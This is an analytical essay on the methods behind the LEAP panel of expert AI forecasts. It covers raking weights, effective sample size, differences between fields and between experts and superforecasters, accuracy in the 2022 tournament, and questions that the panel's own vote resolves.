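|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 26.00 | 6.00 | 66.00 | 28.0 | 8.0 |
| Round 1, ties | 1.00 | 13.00 | 7.17 | 78.83 | 14.0 | 8.2 |
| Round 1, job | 2.20 | 11.61 | 15.80 | 70.39 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| Round 2, ties | 2.23 | 11.77 | 15.76 | 70.24 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Round 2, job | 2.23 | 11.77 | 15.77 | 70.23 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
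| Final weight per person | 1.12 | 0.45 | 2.63 | 1.06 | | |

After two rounds the weights have almost stopped changing. A laboratory employee's answer counts nearly six times as much if they have no ties to effective altruism as the answer of someone with ties and no laboratory job. The weights of the two people with both a laboratory job and ties end up close to their starting values, because the two corrections nearly cancel out.

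Raking matches the total for each characteristic but not for combinations of them. If 8 percent of the people on the invitation list had both characteristics, such people would still make up only 2.2 percent of the weighted panel, and the procedure would not reveal the gap. Mercer and colleagues reduced this problem in their study by also matching pairs of demographic characteristics. LEAP's organisers could try the same with ties and laboratory jobs, but in this example the answers of two people would then have to count as those of eight.

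To find a weighted median, the organiser sorts the answers and adds up their weights in order until she reaches half the total weight. If five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 percent, the ordinary median is 30 percent. If the last person has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1 each, the total weight is 7. The running total passes 3.5 at the fourth answer, so the weighted median is 40 percent.

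### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a result less precise because it depends more heavily on a few people. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted respondents that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

In the example, using the unrounded weights:

100² ÷ (2 × 1.12² + 26 × 0.45² + 6 × 2.63² + 66 × 1.06²) ≈ 10,000 ÷ 124 ≈ 81

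After reweighting, the 100 answers are about as precise as 81 equally weighted ones. For a simple random sample with opinion split evenly, that loss would widen the margin of error from 9.8 to 10.9 percentage points. The six people who have only the laboratory job account for a third of the sum of squared weights, so if opinions vary about as much in every group, they also account for a third of the chance error.

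The formula describes only the loss of precision. That loss is worth accepting if the weights remove a larger bias, but the effective sample size can't show whether they do.

If the organisers weighted LEAP's 339 experts only to give its four fields equal influence, the effective sample size would fall slightly, to about 324. Weighting by characteristics that few respondents share, such as a job at a top laboratory, reduces it more. Readers could judge each result's precision better from an effective sample size published beside it than from the total of 339.

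### LEAP's targets

Murphy and colleagues use the following targets for their experts. A top laboratory here means one of the ten that developed the 20 AI models trained with the most computing power.

| Characteristic | Target |
|---|---|
| Years of relevant experience | 0–10: 43%; 11–15: 24%; 16–20: 13%; 21 or more: 20% |
| Age | 18–29: 16%; 30–44: 56%; 45–64: 23%; 65 or over: 5% |
| Ties to effective altruism | 15% |
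| Gender | Men 78%; women 20%; non-binary or self-described 2% |
| Continent | North America 60%; Europe 23%; Asia 14%; other 3% |
| Education | Postgraduate degree 75% |
| Job at a top laboratory | 18% |
| Field | 25% each |

All the targets except the last come from the first round of invitations. The organisers chose many of the later invitees to fill gaps, for example at think tanks where few people had replied, so targets based on the full list would have depended partly on who had not answered the first email. The later invitees' answers still receive weights and count towards the results.

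The 25 percent for each field is a choice about whose views should count, not a measurement. It fits awkwardly with the laboratory target. LEAP's organisers sort respondents by current employer, so practically everyone on the panel who works at a top laboratory should belong to the industry group. If 18 percent of the weight goes to laboratory staff and 25 percent to industry as a whole, then:

laboratory staff's share of the industry weight = 18 ÷ 25 = 72 percent

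Industry made up 36 percent of the names on the original list, so laboratory staff can have been at most half of the industry group. Each target is reasonable alone, but together they give the top laboratories a larger share of the industry group than they had on the original list, so staff at companies such as Databricks and Waymo lose influence. Setting the laboratory target at no more than 50 percent of the industry group's weight would avoid this.

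### What the weights did to the panel

Murphy and colleagues compare the first-wave respondents with the targets before and after weighting.

| Characteristic | Before weighting | After weighting | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 28% | 12% | 14% |
| Job at a top laboratory | 8% | 16% | 18% |
| Living in North America | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| Average age | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 12 | 13 | 14 |
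| Postgraduate degree | 77% | 79% | 75% |
| Industry | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Men | 78% | 78% | 77% |

The weights corrected most of the two large imbalances. The share of laboratory staff rose from ten points below its target to two points below, and the share for effective altruism fell from above the target in this table to two points below it. The share with a postgraduate degree was already slightly too high, and the weights raised it further. The remaining differences are too small to matter much.

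It is still odd that any differences remain, because raking that runs to completion matches every total it uses. The organisers may have calculated the weights from everyone who answered any of the first three waves, while this comparison covers only the first. They may also have capped the largest weights to protect precision, which would explain why laboratory staff reached only 16 percent. The averages for age and experience can differ even when raking is complete, because it matched only the bands, and someone with 22 years of experience counts the same as someone with 40.

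Assuming again that all the laboratory staff belong to industry, the table also shows how differently the weights treat people within that group. Laboratory staff went from 8 to 16 percent of the panel, while the rest of industry went from 15 to 9 percent. The average laboratory employee therefore counts about three times as much as the average colleague at another company:

(16 ÷ 8) ÷ (9 ÷ 15) ≈ 3.3

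### How far the forecasts moved

Murphy and colleagues report that the weights don't substantially change any of their results. To measure the effect, they calculate a standardised shift for every forecast:

standardised shift = (weighted median − unweighted median) ÷ standard deviation of the unweighted forecasts

A shift of −0.1 means weighting lowered the median by a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the experts' answers vary. The table summarises the shifts in the experts' forecasts in each of the first three waves.

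| Wave | Largest fall | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, general progress | −0.24 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 2, science | −0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3, adoption | −0.23 | −0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Reweighting barely moved at least half of the second-wave medians, and the typical shift in the other waves was also close to zero. The effects on the public's forecasts, which the organisers weight to match the US population, were slightly smaller.

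These are summaries by wave, so they don't show which forecasts moved most, but the spread of answers to a single question gives an idea of what the shifts mean. On the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the combined predictions have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and disagreement between experts accounts for 47 percent of the variance:

standard deviation between experts ≈ 22 × √0.47 ≈ 15 points

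A shift of 0.07 would change this forecast by about one point. A shift of 0.38, the largest in the table, would change it by nearly six points, which is a lot for a median of 18 percent. On the question about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the standard deviation of the answers must be near 30 points, so a shift of 0.38 would be about 11 points. The actual shift on either question may have been much smaller. But a reader who cares about one particular forecast would benefit from seeing its weighted and unweighted medians side by side, because its shift could be much larger than the typical one.

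Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a shift look smaller than it is. For a question about an occupational employment index, Murphy and colleagues cap answers at an increase of 4,000 percentage points, so at least a few answers must have been enormous. Suppose 98 of 100 experts answer between 0 and 30, and two answer 4,000. The standard deviation is then about 560, so if weighting moved the median from 10 to 20, the shift would be only 0.02 standard deviations.

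Opposite corrections can also cancel each other out. In the example with 100 respondents, suppose the 66 people with neither characteristic put the chance of rapid progress at 30 percent and everyone else puts it at 50 percent. The unweighted average is 36.8 percent. Correcting only for effective altruism would lower it to 34.2, and correcting only for laboratory jobs would raise it to 38.2. Raking on both gives 36.0, less than a point below the unweighted average. LEAP's organisers could rule this out by reporting the effect of each characteristic separately.

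Murphy and colleagues weight LEAP's published medians, but they use the unweighted answers in their statistical tests of whether groups differ, including the tests between experts and the public. Policy experts therefore have more influence on those tests than on the published medians. The organisers don't weight the superforecasters' answers either.

### How much bias raking removes

Mercer and colleagues tested weighting on questions whose answers were already known from high-quality government surveys, whereas LEAP's organisers can't check their weighted forecasts for 2030 against the truth. In 2016 Mercer's team collected more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that run online panels of volunteers, then compared the results with 24 benchmarks, such as how many people vote, smoke or own a home.

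They tried raking and two more elaborate methods, separately and in combination. They ran each version once with demographics alone (age, sex, education, race and region) and once with four political characteristics added, such as party and voter registration.

| Adjustment | Average bias, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 |
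| Best result from any method | 6.0 |

Raking on demographics removed only 8 percent of the average bias, and adding the political characteristics increased this to 25 percent. The more elaborate methods never outperformed raking by more than 0.3 points, so LEAP's organisers probably lose little by using raking.

The choice of characteristics made much more difference, especially when they were closely related to the question. The average bias on questions about political engagement was 22.3 points before weighting. Weighting by demographics reduced it by 2.9 points, while weighting by the full set of characteristics reduced it by 11.7. For questions about personal finances, the political characteristics made the results slightly worse.

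Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias after raking on the full set stayed at 6.3.

The percentages don't apply directly to LEAP. Mercer and colleagues studied volunteers from the general public, whereas LEAP's organisers chose whom to invite. The panel companies had also filled demographic quotas in advance, so demographic weighting had less to correct. Even so, the study supports LEAP's decision to go beyond age and gender. Ties to effective altruism and laboratory jobs are LEAP's closest equivalents to party and voter registration, because they could plausibly affect both a person's forecasts and their willingness to reply. The study also gives good reason to doubt that eight characteristics capture most of the bias.

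### What the weights assume

Weighting removes non-response bias only if respondents resemble the non-respondents who share their characteristics. That is a lot to assume about laboratory staff. Eight percent of the first-wave respondents, at most 27 people, worked at a top laboratory, and they account for 16 percent of the weighted result. If laboratory staff who agree to monthly surveys differ from those who don't, weighting increases the effect of those differences on the result.

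Suppose one in ten laboratory staff would answer, and those who would answer put the chance of some event at 60 percent, while their silent colleagues put it at 40. Everybody outside the laboratories says 30 percent, whether or not they reply. Using LEAP's shares:

true average of the list = 0.18 × 42 + 0.82 × 30 ≈ 32.2 percent

unweighted respondents = 0.08 × 60 + 0.92 × 30 = 32.4 percent

weighted respondents = 0.18 × 60 + 0.82 × 30 = 35.4 percent

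The weighted sample matches the list exactly, but the weights make the forecast worse. If the staff who didn't respond had also said 60 percent, the true average would have been 35.4 percent and the weights would have removed the whole error. The respondents' answers are the same in both cases, so the organisers can't tell whether the weights improve the forecast or make it worse.

The same problem limits what we can learn from LEAP's stable results. They show that the forecasts depend little on the measured characteristics, at least in combination, which is a useful answer to critics who think that people with ties to effective altruism pulled the medians a long way. But they don't show that non-response bias is small. Suppose half the people on a list are enthusiasts who would say 60 percent and half are sceptics who would say 20 percent, with the same mix at every age, on every continent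 and in every field. The average for the whole list is 40 percent. If enthusiasts are twice as likely to reply, the respondents' average is about 47 percent, and weighting on age, continent or field won't change it.

Organisers would need to weight on something closer to the opinion itself, such as whether a person already expected rapid progress before the survey began. They seldom know this about people who didn't reply. Public statements might reveal it for well-known scientists, but rarely for engineers.

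The targets can also be wrong. If Murphy and colleagues missed some invitees' ties to effective altruism, the 15 percent target is too low and the weights reduce that group's influence too much.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their list may omit experts with different views, and that the characteristics they use may not capture all the variation in opinion. Raking can't correct for the omitted experts, because it only adjusts the weights of people who answered. If LEAP's organisers decided that serving regulators should make up 5 percent of the panel, but no regulators were among the respondents, they could not rake to that target. The first step would be to divide 5 percent by the regulators' share of respondents, which would be zero.

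## Whether the make-up of the panel changes the forecasts or their accuracy

Experts from LEAP's four fields made similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared them on 14 questions where it is clear which answers mean faster progress. Many of these questions called for forecasts for several years, or for low, middle and high estimates, so there were 68 forecasts in all. Comparing the six pairs of fields on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 of them, or 7.8 percent, showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 20.

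Murphy and colleagues conclude that differences in field do not explain why experts disagree. They say this casts doubt on the popular belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff optimistic.

### Whether the tests could have missed a real difference

A non-significant result can mean that two groups agree or that they are too small to reveal a disagreement. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the panel by field makes their tests less sensitive.

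They used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether members of one group tend to give higher answers than members of another. They measured the size of each gap with a statistic called Cliff's δ:

δ = share of pairs in which the first group's member answers higher − share in which the second group's member does

If you repeatedly drew one economist and one computer scientist at random, and the economist gave the higher answer in 60 percent of the pairs and the lower answer in 40 percent, δ would be 0.2. When two groups really agree, chance still moves δ away from zero, with a standard error that depends on the size of the groups:

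standard error of δ ≈ √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) ÷ (3 × n₁ × n₂)]

With 76 computer scientists and 76 industry staff, the standard error of δ is 0.094. A test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error, which is a δ of 0.26 here. In the second wave, the Forecasting Research Institute had answers from 57 industry staff and 60 economists, so δ would have had to be about 0.30 for the same chance of detection.

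Experts' forecasts of the share of work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the forecasts followed a bell curve, the tests would reliably detect a gap between two fields only if it was at least seven or eight points, which is large compared with the median forecast of 18 percent. They would detect a four-point gap only about one time in three.

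The 408 comparisons are more informative together than individually. If every pair of fields differed by the equivalent of four points on every forecast, about a third of the comparisons would have been significant, but only 8 percent were. Moderate differences between the fields therefore can't be common.

The 32 significant results could still be concentrated in one pair of fields. Each pair accounts for 68 comparisons, so if all 32 came from comparing economists with industry staff, those two groups would differ on nearly half of their forecasts. A count for each pair would show whether they are concentrated, and would test the popular belief about economists better than the overall total does.

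### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Murphy and colleagues found significant differences between experts and superforecasters in 31 percent of forecasts, about four times the rate between fields. With 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, the standard error of δ is 0.083. This makes the tests only slightly more sensitive than those between fields, so the two rates can be compared. Economists' forecasts therefore seem to resemble computer scientists' forecasts more than experts' forecasts resemble those of superforecasters.

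Experts differed significantly from the public on 91 percent of forecasts, partly because more than 1,000 members of the public took part, which made even small gaps detectable. The gaps were also larger than those between experts and superforecasters, with a δ of 0.16 across the forecasts compared with about 0.10. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 percent of forecasts and more in 21 percent.

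The first two rows below come from Murphy and colleagues, and the last two from the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's eighth wave. The third and fourth rows are about software tasks, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
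| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year when AI completes eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

In the first three waves, superforecasters usually expected less progress than experts when the two groups disagreed, but not always. The table shows that their median was less than half the experts' on autonomous vehicles and almost double on drugs. Replacing some experts with superforecasters would therefore lower some forecasts and raise others, so an organiser could not correct for it with a single adjustment.

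Where experts studied may affect their forecasts more than their field does. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI decades sooner than those educated in North America. In 2023, those educated in Asia expected it 11 years sooner than everyone else. A panel balanced by field could therefore still give a different date if it recruited more people educated on one continent.

### The heads of AI companies

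Forecasts differ most between LEAP's experts and the people who run the leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Elon Musk, who leads xAI, agreed with someone's claim that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2 percent between January 2025 and the end of 2030.

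Murphy and colleagues concede that they can't directly compare company leaders' public predictions with LEAP's forecasts, because the leaders did not answer the same questions. Public predictions also carry no prize for accuracy and may help to attract investors.

Working in the industry doesn't seem to be enough to explain the leaders' early dates, since LEAP's industry staff mostly agree with the experts in other fields. But only 20 of the 76 industry staff work at the five leading companies, so the panel is weak evidence about what those companies' researchers expect.

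### Economists and AI specialists on the economy

Karger and colleagues found a clearer disagreement between fields in their study of AI and the US economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They recruited economists from among published authors, event speakers and staff at the top 100 economics institutions. The industry staff came from the developers of leading models and from heavily funded start-ups, and the policy specialists came mainly from American think tanks.

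Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The response rate was only 3 percent, but the survey took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour. After the researchers checked group membership, 69 economists, 27 industry staff and 25 policy specialists remained. They combined the last two groups as "AI experts", and also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

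Respondents first gave an overall forecast for each economic outcome, then forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. The labour force participation rate in the table is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
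|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

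AI experts and economists give almost identical overall forecasts for the next few years, but they diverge on what very capable AI would eventually do to the economy. When they assume rapid progress, AI experts raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s by 2.3 percentage points, while economists raise theirs by only one. AI experts also lower their forecast of labour force participation by six points, and economists lower theirs by 3.3. An economy growing at 5.3 percent a year doubles in about 13 years, compared with 20 years at 3.5 percent.

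The overall forecasts mostly hide this disagreement because few people think the rapid scenario is likely. The average economist gave it a 14 percent chance. At that probability, a gap of 1.8 points in the rapid scenario changes expected growth by only about a quarter of a point:

0.14 × (5.3 − 3.5) ≈ 0.25 points

Experts from LEAP's four fields may likewise give similar overall forecasts but disagree, by field, about what would follow from rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues plan to ask for employment forecasts under each of LEAP's three scenarios, which would help show whether the four groups disagree in this way.

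To explain their caution, the economists often wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. AI experts may be underestimating these obstacles, or economists may be relying too much on comparisons with technologies that could not do research or run a business.

The gap between economists and AI experts is still modest compared with the uncertainty in their forecasts. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median economist gave low and high estimates of 1 and 7 percent, and the median AI expert gave 2.3 and 9.3 percent. Karger and colleagues report that differences between groups are small relative to disagreement within them. Only 47 AI experts answered the growth question, and they included both industry staff and policy specialists, so readers cannot tell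 from these medians whether one of the two caused the gap.

Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. This is an argument for having economists on the panel. An organiser could even divide the work, taking the chance of each scenario from AI specialists and its consequences from economists:

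expected growth = sum over the scenarios of (AI specialists' probability × economists' growth forecast)

Such a forecast would use each group for what it knows best, although it would no longer describe what any actual group believes.

### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

If two groups have nearly the same median forecast, their medians will be nearly equally accurate whatever happens. For example, if the median is 17 percent among economists and 19 percent among computer scientists, and the true figure is 40 percent, the errors are 23 and 21 points. Comparing accuracy is more useful when the groups' forecasts clearly differ.

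In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the subject experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts. Organisers therefore can't rely on debate to cancel out the effect of whom they invite.

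By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
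| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. On these four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

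The climate questions suggest that the experts were more accurate about AI because they had higher expectations of technology, rather than because they knew the subject better. They expected more than the superforecasters did in both subjects, which helped them on AI because it advanced quickly. Green technology did not, and their forecasts about it were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

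Across all the resolved questions, experts answering questions in their own subject were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Combining many forecasts helped far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. But even the medians did not beat a simple extrapolation of the existing trend.

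### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of LEAP's forecasts already look too low. Its fourth wave closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert in that wave expected the best AI score on the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

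That score is five correct answers out of 15, so luck may have played a large part. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, the model's true success rate could be from about 12 to 62 percent. But the forecast was about the score itself, and the median expert expected it years later than it happened.

The experts' forecast for FrontierMath was probably too low as well, by a large margin, but closer than the public's. In the first wave, the median expert expected AI to solve 75 percent of the problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the fourth and hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model that solves nearly all the hardest problems should solve well over 75 percent of the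 easier ones.

Progress on longer software tasks has also been fast. When the eighth wave opened in April 2026, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters.

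These early results exaggerate how often experts are too cautious. A forecast of the best score by 2030 can turn out too low at any time, because the best score can only rise, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030 ends. Nearly all the forecasts proved wrong so far will therefore be underestimates, even if just as many of the LEAP experts' other forecasts turn out to be too high.

Forecasts for a single completed year avoid this problem, and they look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of predictions for 2025. It finds that the median forecast was basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly describes the combined forecasts for 2025 as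 about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

Epoch AI suggests that respondents misjudged Cybench partly because they did not extend the existing trend. Organisers might therefore improve accuracy more by putting a trend line next to each question than by changing whom they invite. LEAP already shows its members past data where available.

AI systems have recently become another source of forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, which compares AI and human predictions on a changing set of questions. In July 2026, the institute's analysis suggested that AI systems had caught up with superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the results are more consistent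 with AI systems equalling superforecasters than with surpassing them. If AI systems can match people chosen purely for forecasting skill, the strongest reason to recruit human experts is that they know things nobody has published.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An organiser could also weight each expert's forecasts by the expert's accuracy. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for subjects such as engineering safety, where data are scarce. Experts answer the real questions along with test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. The organiser then gives more weight to those who did well on the test questions.

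For each test question, experts state three values. They should think there is a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50 percent chance that it lies below the second and a 95 percent chance that it lies below the third. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the lowest value once, between the lowest and the middle nine times, between the middle and the highest nine times, and above the highest once. To measure how far an expert departs from this pattern, the organiser calculates:

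statistic = 2 × number of questions × sum of [observed share × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)]

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The table compares two invented experts.

| | Below the lowest | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
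| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| First expert | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Second expert | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.0007 |

The second expert was surprised by a high result six times out of 20, as someone who underestimates AI might be, and would have almost no influence. Calibration alone would reward people for giving very wide ranges, so the organiser also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges:

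weight = calibration score × information score

Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight at all.

Cooke and others have tested performance weighting by setting the weights with some test questions and measuring accuracy on the rest. Performance weights have usually done better than equal weights in these tests, though the advantage is smaller than when researchers use the same questions for both steps. Most of the studies had only a few experts. In a panel of several hundred, a median cancels out many individual errors, so there is less to gain from weighting.

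LEAP could apply the method fairly easily because its members already give low, middle and high estimates, and many of its questions will have answers within a year or two. Murphy and colleagues intend to identify the most accurate members and see what they expect in the longer run.

Suitable test questions are hard to find. Experts who follow the news already know how past benchmarks turned out, so the organisers have to ask for forecasts and wait for the results. Those results also tend to be correlated. A good year for AI produces high scores in mathematics, programming and science, so 20 benchmark questions may test little more than whether someone expected a good year. A person who always predicts rapid progress would seem to be a good forecaster until progress slowed.

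The choice of test could change which group looks more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, four AI questions would have favoured the subject experts, while the two climate questions would have favoured the superforecasters.

Short-term accuracy may not be a good guide to whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so weighting people by accuracy would not have clearly favoured higher or lower estimates of those risks. The institute hopes to learn more from the questions that resolve in 2030.

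Performance weights would also change what the panel represents. LEAP's median is supposed to describe the views of experts whom policymakers might consult. If 20 accurate people had most of the weight, the forecast might be better, but it would no longer be a summary of expert opinion. Organisers could publish both the weighted forecast and the unweighted median.

### When the panel's own vote decides the answer

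Some LEAP questions have no outside measure, so the organisers use the panel's later opinion as the answer. In the first wave, they described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent.

In their November 2025 paper, Murphy and colleagues presented the forecast that 23 percent of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. These are different claims. One expert might be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most will choose "moderate". Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23 percent, but the first sees no chance that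 a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23 percent chance.

The paper's notes describe the question in two ways, as the probability that panelists will choose a scenario and as the percentage who will. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, the institute revised both the report and the announcement. The comments also mention a detailed explanation of the error by a writer who uses the name titotal.

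The mistake also affects comparisons between groups. Members of the public gave the rapid scenario 26 percent on average, slightly more than the experts, although they expected less progress on most other questions. Since the question was about how LEAP's panelists will vote, members of the public may simply have thought that experts are easily impressed by AI. LEAP's 23 percent also isn't comparable to the 14 percent from Karger and colleagues' economists, because the economists were giving the probability of a scenario and the two studies described their scenarios differently.

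Panel membership matters most when the panelists' own views settle the question, because it can then change the answer as well as the forecast. In the eighth wave, the institute asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Its definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

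Imagine that LEAP's original 339 experts voted on a new system in 2045, and that 70 percent of industry staff, 60 percent of computer scientists, 40 percent of economists and 35 percent of policy experts agreed that it was AGI. The result would depend on how the organisers counted the votes:

every member counts equally = (76 × 70 + 76 × 60 + 68 × 40 + 119 × 35) ÷ 339 ≈ 49.5 percent

every field counts equally = (70 + 60 + 40 + 35) ÷ 4 ≈ 51.3 percent

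AGI would already exist by the second method but not by the first. The result could also change if the panel lost a few more policy experts than economists over the years. The organisers have committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so anyone forecasting a vote in 2050 also has to guess whether the panel will still exist and who will be on it.

Scoring forecasts can't reveal a panel's bias when the panel's own votes decide the outcome. If LEAP has too many people who are easily impressed by AI, its forecasts of FrontierMath scores will tend to be too high, and comparing them with the real scores will eventually reveal this. But if the same people predict how the panel will vote and then cast the votes, their bias affects both the forecast and the answer. The forecast could then look very accurate even if most experts outside the panel disagreed with the verdict.

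In an extreme version of such a question, forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put it at 9 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent.

Letting people judge questions like these makes sense because no benchmark measures whether AI outperforms professionals in every occupation, and a vote at least produces an answer. The organisers could make the vote more reliable by deciding now who will be eligible and how much each field will count. They could also ask a separately recruited group to vote, so that forecasters do not judge their own forecasts.
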